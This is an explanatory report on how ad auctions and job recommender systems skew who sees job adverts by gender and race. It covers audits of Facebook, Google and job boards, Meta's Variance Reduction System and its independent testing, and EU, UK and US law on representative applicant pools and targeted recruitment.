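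Suppose an employer targets an advert for electricians at equal numbers of men and women. The bid is $2 per click, the quality score adds 0.2 cents, and the platform predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. The advert is then worth 2.6 cents in an auction for a man and 1.8 cents in one for a woman. If the best competing advert is equally likely to be worth anything from 1 to 3 cents, the employer wins 80% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. Two-thirds of the viewers are therefore men, and a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in predicted click rates has become a ratio of 2 to 1 in views.

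Price can skew the audience even when the predictions are equal. If the platform predicts that 1% of each group will click, the advert is worth 2.2 cents for everyone. But other advertisers may pay more to reach women. If the competing adverts are worth 1.4 to 3.4 cents in auctions for women, the employer wins 40% of those auctions and 60% of the auctions for men.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found this second effect in a field test of an advert for careers in science and technology. They intended it to be gender-neutral, but over 20% more men than women saw it, although the women who saw it were more likely to click. The explanation, as Corpus and Koenecke (2026) summarise it in *Into the Unknown*, is that advertisers competed harder for women, which made women more expensive to reach.

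A platform could defend skew from predicted clicks, since people see adverts that interest them and employers get more clicks for their money. Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Baumann and others showing that if groups really click at different rates, equal delivery reduces clicks even when the predictions are perfect. But employers want qualified applicants, and clicks are a poor guide to who is qualified. In the example, a woman who is a trained electrician also sees the advert less often, unless the platform knows enough about her to predict that she differs from other women.

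### How outsiders audit delivery

Only the platform knows which members of an audience were online and could have seen an advert. Some early auditors posed as users. In one such study, Google showed simulated men adverts for a career coaching service that promised large salaries more often than it did simulated women. This kind of test can reveal a difference but can't show whether the advertiser, the platform or competing bids caused it.

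Later auditors bought adverts themselves, which let them control the targeting. Facebook reports how many men and women an advert reached, so they can work out each group's share of the viewers, a measure called representation among those reached. This share is hard to interpret alone, because an audience that is 60% men could simply mean that more men were online. Auditors therefore run two adverts at the same time, with the same budget and audience. For each advert,

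women reached / men reached = (eligible women / eligible men) × (women's chance of seeing it / men's chance).

The auditors don't know the first factor on the right, but it is the same for both adverts, so dividing one advert's result by the other's cancels it.

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski and colleagues targeted adverts for supermarket jobs and for jobs in AI at the same Facebook audience. Women made up 72% of the people who saw the supermarket adverts and 34% of those who saw the AI adverts. The ratio of women to men was therefore about five times as high for the supermarket adverts (2.57) as for the AI adverts (0.52). This comparison alone cannot show which of the two adverts the platform skewed, but it probably skewed both, because the researchers had built the audience to be roughly half women.

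Race is harder to audit because Meta does not report viewers' race. In the United States, auditors use public voter records to upload lists of Black voters from some areas and White voters from others, then infer viewers' race from their location. Few countries have such records, and the European tests described below covered only gender and age.

### What the audits found

The best-known early audit is *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues. They advertised several kinds of job on Facebook with identical targeting. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, those for supermarket cashiers 85% female, and those for taxi companies 75% Black. In another test, they made the pictures almost transparent, so that software could see them but people could not. Delivery was still skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was analysing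 the pictures before any viewer had reacted to them.

Some job adverts could reach more men than women because more men are qualified for the jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this explanation by pairing real vacancies that needed similar qualifications but had different gender mixes among current workers, such as delivery drivers for the pizza chain Domino's and for the grocery service Instacart. If only qualifications mattered, both adverts in a pair would reach the same mix of men and women. The mixes differed by a statistically significant amount on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, though a few pairs of adverts cannot show that LinkedIn's delivery is even in general.

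Comparing paired adverts doesn't flag a skew that both share, because qualifications might explain it. If women made up 25% of the people reached by each of two adverts for software engineers, the adverts would pass, even if women made up 35% of the qualified people in the audience. Finding that shortfall requires an outside benchmark.

These audits are out of date because platforms have changed their systems and the rules for advertisers, but newer tests still find skew. In the 2025 study by Imana and colleagues, all 18 ordinary adverts checked for race reached an audience whose racial mix was at least 10 percentage points from the study's estimate of a neutral one. Gender gaps were generally smaller, below 5 points in 15 of 18 cases. The adverts were for products and courses rather than jobs.

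### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's main countermeasure, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), came out of a lawsuit about housing. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development brought a complaint, and Meta settled with the Justice Department in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta agreed to build the system and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. The settlement requires the system only for housing adverts, but Meta chose to extend it to job and credit adverts.

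The system switches on when an advertiser labels an advert as being about housing, employment or credit. Meta also checks for such adverts itself and refuses to run them without the label. The system then works as follows:

1. It calculates the eligible ratio, which is a group's share of all the advert views that people in the chosen audience received on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
2. Once the advert is running, it calculates the delivery ratio, the group's share of the views of this advert.
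3. It adds up the gaps between the two ratios for all groups, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. Meta calls the result the variance.
4. In later auctions, it raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers to bring the variance down.

If women have an eligible ratio of 48% but receive 33% of the views, the variance for gender is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15 points. To correct this, the software would raise bids for people when it expects that reaching them will reduce the gap, or lower bids for others. The part that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but does not receive anyone's gender or race. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

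Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views must have a gender variance of 10 points or less, and 81% must have a race variance of 10 points or less. A limit in percentage points is lax for small groups. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 12% but receive 2% of the views, and White users' share of views is 10 points above their eligible ratio, the variance is exactly 10 points. The advert meets the limit even though Black users received a sixth of the expected share of views.

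The system also counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a perfect score. The targets also give every advert above the minimum size the same weight, so Meta could in principle meet them while leaving the biggest campaigns uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues did not find that it had done this. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, which they used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of the views.

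Meta's system measures gender and race but not age or disability, and it does not check combinations such as Black women. When Kaya and Bogers surveyed 246 people on a Danish recruitment panel, 74 reported unfair treatment while looking for work, and they suspected age far more often than any other cause. The eligible ratio is based on Meta's users rather than the people qualified for a job, so it leaves out anyone who never uses Meta's platforms. Meta built the system to satisfy a US settlement.

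### Does the correction work?

An external reviewer checks whether Meta meets the housing targets, using totals that Meta supplies. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test. They made two copies of each advert and labelled one as housing, which switches the system on. Mislabelling a real housing advert would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget, aimed at a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. The two copies went to different lists so that they would not bid against each other. The researchers tested each advert three times for gender and three times for race, giving 36 pairs.

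The system met the settlement's requirements, bringing the race variance below 10 points in all 18 cases and below 5 in 15. But adverts with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the advert reached fewer people in both groups compared.

Shrinking the audience can make the pool look more diverse without helping anyone. Suppose a job advert reaches 1,000 men and 500 women, and a correction changes this to 450 men and 450 women. Women's share of the audience rises from 33% to 50%, but 50 fewer women hear about the job.

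The employment label evened out delivery less than the housing label did. Without a label, 60% to 65% of the viewers of the hair advert were Black. This fell to 43% to 44% with the housing label, close to the estimated neutral level of 42%, but only to 55% to 60% with the employment or credit label, and the variance stayed above 10 points. This suggests that Meta applies a weaker correction where no settlement binds it. The evidence is thin because the test used one advert on three audiences. The advert was also not for a job, so results for real vacancies might differ.

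### Splitting the budget

A simpler correction is to run a separate campaign for each group. Imana and colleagues divided $20 equally among campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the result with one $20 campaign under the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

Corpus and Koenecke tried a version of this on Google Search with a US state agency that was advertising support for small businesses and wanted equal delivery to men and women. The agency ran the same adverts in two campaigns, one set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise useful actions on its website. The table shows men's share of the views, leaving out users whose gender Google had not inferred.

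| Campaign goal | Original campaign | Separate campaigns for men and women | Separate campaigns that also include users of unknown gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Actions on the website | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Splitting the budget only partly worked. In the first row, the agency spent almost exactly half the budget on each gender, but women received fewer views because their views cost about 10% more. At those prices, it would have needed to spend about 52% on women to get equal views. In the second row, delivery was close to even before the split, which skewed it towards men.

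Google does not let advertisers target users of unknown gender alone, so separate campaigns for men and women leave them out. These users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so excluding them replaces one skew with another. Corpus and Koenecke included them by alternating between two pairs of campaigns, such as women alone with men plus unknown users. This cost less than targeting each gender separately, but in the clicks campaign it moved men's share by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The split campaigns ran for six weeks and the originals for 31, so longer trials might give clearer results.

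Of the two original campaigns, the one set to maximise clicks skewed towards men, while the one set to maximise useful actions did not skew consistently either way. An employer that can track completed applications could try for free to set those as the goal and compare who sees the advert. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of the difference, so the result may not carry over to jobs.

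US employers cannot split a job advert's budget by gender, because platforms bar them from targeting by gender, but a platform could do it for them. Meta already infers the groups for its own system and sells tools that divide budgets automatically. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off predictions of relevance for job, housing and credit adverts. For those users, that would remove the skew caused by predicted clicks, but not the skew caused by price.

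### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe, equality bodies have put pressure on Meta. The campaign group Global Witness posted real job adverts on Facebook without restricting them by gender. In its UK test, men made up 96% of the people shown an advert for mechanics and 75% of those shown one for pilots, while women made up 95% of those shown one for nursery nurses and 77% of those shown one for psychologists. CNN reported that the group found similar patterns in tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa.

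These tests did not control for qualifications, and most qualified mechanics are men. They show that delivery followed stereotypes, but not how many women missed adverts that an even-handed system would have shown them.

This was enough for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann brought a complaint, and on 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute reasoned in three steps:

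1. Showing job adverts is a service, so equal treatment law applies to the platform as well as to employers.
2. The tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut and did not.
3. Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any that it finds.

MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that Meta acknowledged its algorithm can use gender data but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. Meta pointed to its ban on targeting job adverts by gender, which does not prevent skew in delivery.

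The institute did not find age discrimination, although the complainants' tests had also shown differences by age. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, considers the ruling the first in Europe to hold a big technology company to account under national equal treatment law (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, October 2026). Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

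France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found indirect discrimination based on sex, recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave the company three months to act. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

The Dutch institute issues opinions and the French watchdog issues recommendations, so neither can force Meta to comply. In her interview a year after the French ruling, Bannor called the Dutch decision a precedent but mentioned no change that Meta had made in response. In the US, court oversight of the housing settlement was set to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

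### Job recommendations

Job platforms also choose which vacancies to suggest to each person. Fabris and colleagues describe systems that combine machine-learning predictions with fixed filters and sorting by skills, location or industry. Unlike adverts, these suggestions need not involve an auction, so price may play no part, but predicted interest can skew them in the same way.

Auditors can test recommendations by creating pairs of fictitious job seekers who differ only in gender. Zhang and Kuhn (2024) did this on four Chinese job boards in *Understanding Algorithmic Bias in Job Recommender Systems*. Jobs recommended only to the woman in a pair offered lower pay, asked for less experience and came from smaller firms, though most of these differences were modest. The wording differed much more, with more stereotypically feminine language in the women's jobs. Zhang and Kuhn concluded that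 the boards' matching software was mainly responsible, because it used the person's stated gender directly.

Removing gender from the software's inputs should help where the software uses it directly, as on those boards, but other information can stand in for gender. Facebook once offered a tool, Special Ad Audiences, that found users similar to the people on an advertiser's list without using gender or age. When Sapiezynski and colleagues gave it a list of Facebook employees, their job advert still went mostly to men, and mostly to people aged 25 to 34.

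A platform could instead adjust the list of recommendations after the software has ranked the jobs. Suppose a woman's top five jobs have predicted click rates of 12%, 11%, 10%, 9% and 8%, and only the third is well paid, while a man with the same CV sees three well-paid jobs. The next well-paid jobs in her ranking have predicted rates of 7% and 6%. Replacing the last two jobs on her list with these gives her three well-paid jobs as well. Her expected number of clicks, a measure of relevance, falls by 8%, from 0.50 to 0.46.

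That 8% may be too high. The software learned partly from clicks on jobs it had already chosen to show, so it may underestimate women's interest in jobs it rarely showed them. The figure also measures only clicks, and job seekers might be happy to click less if they were shown better-paid jobs. A platform could test this by giving the adjusted lists to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves on how many people apply, for which jobs, and whether they get interviews.

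Few researchers have tested corrections in practice. Kaya and Bogers note that most work on fairness in recommendation uses hiring only as an example, and that attempts to detect and reduce bias in algorithmic hiring are rare. They cite a proposal by Borisyuk and others that redistributes recommended jobs to make results fairer to companies, but this does not necessarily make the recommendations fairer to job seekers. LinkedIn's large experiment with re-ranking had little downside for recruiters, but it changed which candidates recruiters saw rather than which jobs people saw.

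## Does the law require a representative applicant pool, and does it allow targeted recruitment?

The law usually doesn't require employers to correct a skewed applicant pool. The EU's AI Act will require representative data, but mainly in the records developers use to build hiring software. In the UK and the US, only Northern Ireland makes ordinary private employers record which groups their applicants belong to and act on what they find. Almost everywhere, employers may remove barriers that keep people from applying. Recruitment aimed at one group is lawful within limits in Europe but is now legally contested in the US.

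### What the AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act's rules for high-risk hiring systems were due to apply from August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would explain how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management.

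Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom employers will use the system. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This applies to hiring, because rejections influence who applies later. But Article 10 does not require any vacancy to attract a representative pool, so a vendor could comply just by gathering more records of women.

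White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists "sufficiently representative datasets" among the core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or unclear. The Act does not specify whether the data should match past applicants, the qualified labour force or the general population, and choosing a benchmark for an applicant pool raises the same problem. It also does not specify whether a small group needs its proportional share or enough records for accurate predictions. Standards may eventually answer these questions. Spain's AI supervisor lists draft standards on dataset quality and on managing bias in its *Data and data governance guideline*.

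### Does the employer's "input data" include the applicant pool?

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as an employer, that controls the input data to ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Input data are whatever a system receives and bases its output on, so they include the applications fed into a ranking tool. An employer has some control over these applications because it writes the form and chooses where to advertise.

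On a broad reading, an employer whose faulty form leaves it with ten men and two women would breach this rule. On a narrower reading, the employer only has to give the tool the kind of data it was built for, and not, say, Spanish CVs if the developer tested it on English ones. The narrower reading seems more likely. A ranking tool is meant to rank the people who applied, and it can do that with a pool of 12 however the pool was formed. The broad reading would also create a major duty for employers that use AI, but not for those with the same form and a human screener. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the duty has not yet begun.

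Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life after release, to check that it still complies with the Act, including Article 10. As He and colleagues note, the Act does not specify how to design this monitoring, so it does not require providers to report pool diversity. The European Commission's *Article 72* sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance and a template, three months before the hiring rules start. If the template included each group's share of applicants, it would do more for input fairness than anything now in the Act. The rules on sensitive data would make that figure harder to collect for ethnicity and disability than for age and sex.

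### Which recruitment tools count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software for placing targeted job adverts. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, explains that such software can affect which candidates learn about a vacancy, and so cannot benefit from the exceptions for minor tasks. Other examples show where the boundary lies:

| Software | High-risk? |
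|---|---|
| Chooses which social media users see a vacancy | Yes |
| Searches job boards and CV databases for candidates | Yes |
| Helps an employment agency suggest vacancies to job seekers | Yes |
| Ranks vacancies for a job seeker who runs the tool herself | No |
| Flags discriminatory wording in adverts | No |
| Places general adverts for the employer's brand | No |
| Analyses anonymised records of past hiring for signs of bias | In scope, but exempt |

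Employers can therefore check their wording and audit their past decisions without taking on the high-risk duties. The brand adverts are a gap, since a campaign that reaches mainly men can influence who later looks for the employer's vacancies. Recommendations on a commercial job board fall somewhere between the agency's tool and the job seeker's own. These examples come from guidelines that were still a draft in mid-2026, and the Commission may update them, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

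Classing advert delivery as high-risk matters most for the largest platforms. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole authority over providers of AI systems built into very large online platforms, such as Facebook and LinkedIn. Under the text published by the European Union, the office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. The Dutch and French bodies that found Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminatory had no comparable powers. But the AI Office would enforce duties about data and monitoring, and a platform might meet them while its adverts still reached men and women unevenly.

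### Duties that do not depend on AI

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive (2023) applies whether or not an employer uses software. Article 5 requires employers to use gender-neutral vacancy notices and job titles, recruit without discrimination, and tell applicants the starting pay or pay range. It also bars them from asking about past pay. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write these rules into national law. The trials of gender-neutral titles found no significant average effect on who applied, so the rule on titles will probably not change many applicant pools. The rule on pay may do more, because it gives people information about the job.

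In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination in recruitment but does not require private employers to examine who applies. Public authorities must also consider how to encourage people from a protected group to take part in public life and other activities where few of them do, but they need not achieve any particular result.

Northern Ireland goes much further, because of its history of discrimination between Catholics and Protestants. Under the Fair Employment and Treatment Order 1998, private employers with more than ten full-time staff must register with the Equality Commission, monitor the community background of employees and applicants, and submit a return each year. At least every three years, they must review whether members of both communities have "fair participation". If not, they must consider affirmative action, such as encouraging applications from the underrepresented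 community. The order covers one trait in a small labour market, but it shows that a government can require employers to measure their applicant pools routinely.

### US rules start from the people who applied

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance between a workforce and the available labour force. Courts have sometimes accepted very skewed applicant pools. In *EEOC v. Consolidated Service Systems* (1993), a small Korean-owned cleaning company in Chicago recruited mainly by word of mouth. Koreans made up 73% of its applicants but at most 3% of the area's cleaners, so the representation ratio for everyone else was about 0.28. The federal appeals court found no intentional discrimination, because word of mouth was also the cheapest way to recruit.

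Another appeals court had been stricter in *United States v. Georgia Power* (1973), where a mostly white company recruited through referrals and visits to mostly white colleges. It is much easier to show that a recruitment method is unlawful when the employer itself has excluded a group in the past.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of software that substantially assists hiring decisions. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by their combinations. The city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job in the format the employer requires. Someone who gave up on the form is not a candidate, so the pool of ten men and two women would still have a perfect impact ratio for sex. The auditor may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data,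 so a group could be dropped from the comparison as its underrepresentation worsened. For example, the auditor could leave out a group that fell from 150 people in a dataset of 5,000 to 90.

The law still helps with input fairness in one way, by requiring employers to publish the number of applicants in each category. Anyone with a benchmark can use these numbers to calculate a representation ratio. But the figures often combine many jobs or several employers, so a low ratio is limited evidence about any one vacancy.

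California's rules start earlier in the hiring process, with job advertising. Regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems, including software that directs job adverts to targeted groups. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations do not require anti-bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how well, and what it did about the results. An employer that checks who saw its adverts and corrects a skew is therefore better placed if someone sues.

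Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. It also exempted the use of AI solely to expand an applicant pool to increase diversity. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law appears to drop the general duty of care and rely on notices, explanations and human review, which would help applicants more than people who never applied.

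### When people who never applied can sue

Most discrimination claims begin with a rejection, but a job seeker who was deterred from applying was never rejected. The US Supreme Court addressed this in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about a trucking company that kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. The Court held that people who had not applied could still receive compensation, because a consistently enforced discriminatory policy can make applying futile. Each had to prove that they would have applied but for the discrimination.

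That test works for a policy that everyone knows about, but a woman who never saw an advert will find it much harder to meet because she does not know what she missed. California's employment regulations help a little by counting as an applicant anyone who can prove that an alleged discriminatory practice deterred them from applying. The eight women who gave up on a badly designed form could try to use this definition, because they know they started it.

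Challenging a neutral barrier, such as a badly designed application form, usually means relying on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, even if no one intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. Individuals can still sue because Congress has not repealed the rule. Older job seekers have less protection in parts of the country, because two federal appeals courts held in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019) that outside applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute.

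EU law is more generous because it does not always require an identifiable victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian door-installation company had said publicly that the company would not hire immigrants because customers objected. The EU Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination because such statements are likely to dissuade people from applying. A public equality body could bring the case even though nobody had complained of being turned away. In *NH* (2020), the Court extended the principle to a lawyer who said on the radio that he would not employ gay people, although he was not recruiting at the time. Great Britain's Equality Act has included a similar rule since January 2024.

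These cases concern open hostility. The Dutch ruling against Meta suggests that European bodies may also accept test adverts as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group, without requiring anyone to identify the people who missed the vacancy.

### Positive action in Europe

EU law allows member states to permit positive action, meaning measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. It does not require them to. The Court of Justice has set the limits in a series of cases about women in public employment:

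- In *Kalanke* (1995), the city of Bremen automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half the posts. The Court rejected the automatic preference.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because an equally qualified man could still get the job if reasons specific to him tipped the balance.
- In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were underrepresented.
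- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a less qualified candidate from the underrepresented sex for a professorship.

The Court is thus stricter the closer a measure comes to deciding who gets the job. Measures that only widen the pool should be safer still, since they leave every later decision open. However, the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special categories of data, so an employer cannot have Facebook show a vacancy to people it has profiled as belonging to an ethnic minority. The employer could still advertise in a minority newspaper.

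Section 158 of Britain's Equality Act allows employers to take positive action when they reasonably think that people who share a protected characteristic suffer a related disadvantage, have different needs, or take part in an activity at a disproportionately low rate. The employer may then use any proportionate means of encouraging them to take part or of reducing the disadvantage. Measuring the applicant pool helps the employer meet this test. If 20 of 120 applicants are women against a benchmark of 40%, the employer has good grounds for an open day or extra adverts aimed at women. The same share in a pool of 12, or two women, would give much weaker grounds. The employer should stop these measures once the shortfall has gone.

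Under a separate power in section 159, an employer choosing whom to recruit may prefer someone from an underrepresented group only if the candidates are equally qualified and it has no policy of routinely preferring that group. In *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), an employment tribunal ruled against a police force that had treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed its assessments, and then chosen among them partly by protected characteristics. It is less clear which section governs a reserved place on a shortlist. However, the Act allows employers to treat disabled people more favourably than others, so guaranteed interviews for them are lawful.

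### The US dispute over targeted recruitment

On 21 January 2025, President Trump issued an order revoking the earlier one that had required large federal contractors to set placement goals. His order requires contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programmes that break discrimination law. A false certification can lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. The order did not repeal the separate statutes on hiring disabled people and veterans.

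In July 2025, the Justice Department issued guidance telling recipients of federal funds that it is unlawful to require a minimum number of candidates from particular racial groups on interview slates, or any set demographic mix in candidate pools. The department also objects to recruiting in areas or institutions chosen mainly for their racial make-up. It describes its recommendations as non-binding, but a funding recipient that ignores them has to consider possible liability under the False Claims Act.

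The EEOC took a similar position. In March 2025, it and the Justice Department issued joint guidance stating that Title VII's protections cover who is placed on or excluded from a slate of candidates. In February 2026, the EEOC asked a court to make Nike hand over information about alleged discrimination against white workers, and sued a Coca-Cola bottler over an event it held only for female employees. Neither case depends on whether an employer may invite more people to apply, so they are better evidence of the agency's priorities than of the limits of lawful outreach.

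The government argues that Title VII protects individuals, not groups. An employer that reserves two of six interview places for minority candidates may reject someone for those places because of race. On this view, recruiting at a college because of its students' race does the same thing indirectly. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that members of majority groups need not meet a higher standard of proof when they sue. The government also has some support on outreach from *MD/DC/DE Broadcasters Association v. FCC* (2001), in which an appeals court struck down a federal rule that pressed broadcasters to recruit minority applicants. The court reasoned that directing recruitment effort by race leaves less of it for other potential applicants.

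Defenders of targeted recruitment reply that an invitation to apply takes nothing from anyone else. An appeals court agreed in *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), finding that recruiting minority and female applicants is not in itself discrimination. In guidance issued in February 2025, sixteen state attorneys general described broad recruitment as lawful and encouraged it. The Supreme Court has even upheld some preferences in the final decision. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it allowed a California county to consider sex in choosing a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. Justices have since criticised such reasoning, and the present Court might not follow it.

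Much depends on whether a measure adds opportunities or redistributes a fixed number of them. A slate with six places clearly redistributes them, while an advert in an extra newspaper seems only to add them. A recruiter who has time for five campus visits and swaps one college for another falls somewhere in between. The reason for the choice also matters. If a school district such as Hazelwood now started recruiting at a historically Black college because many qualified teachers graduate there, it would have a good defence under the Justice Department's guidance. If its records showed that it had chosen the college for its racial make-up, they would be evidence against it.

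### What employers can do

The table sorts the countermeasures by how safe they are in law, from widely lawful to barred.

| Countermeasure | EU and Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a form, dropping needless requirements, stating exact thresholds, advertising more widely | Lawful | Lawful |
| Extra outreach to one group, with the job open to all | Lawful where the group is underrepresented and the effort is proportionate | Contested, especially for race and for recipients of federal money |
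| Reserved interview places | Accepted for women in *Badeck*; uncertain in Britain except for disabled people | Contested; the federal government treats them as unlawful |
| Preferring an equally qualified candidate | Lawful if not automatic | Contested, despite *Johnson* |
| Showing a vacancy only to one group | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Barred, with narrow exceptions |
| Fixed hiring quotas | Generally barred | Barred, except in rare court orders |

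The same distinctions apply to re-ranking software. A rule that reserves places on a shortlist of applicants reserves interview places, even if an algorithm applies it. Using the rule earlier, to choose whom a recruiter invites to apply, looks more like outreach, but a recruiter who can contact only 50 people is still allocating a scarce opportunity. In the US, an employer that depends on federal money would be safer removing whatever skews the search, such as a needless degree filter, than setting a target by race or sex. It can then measure whether the pool changes by asking applicants to volunteer their race and sex, which does not in itself favour anyone.
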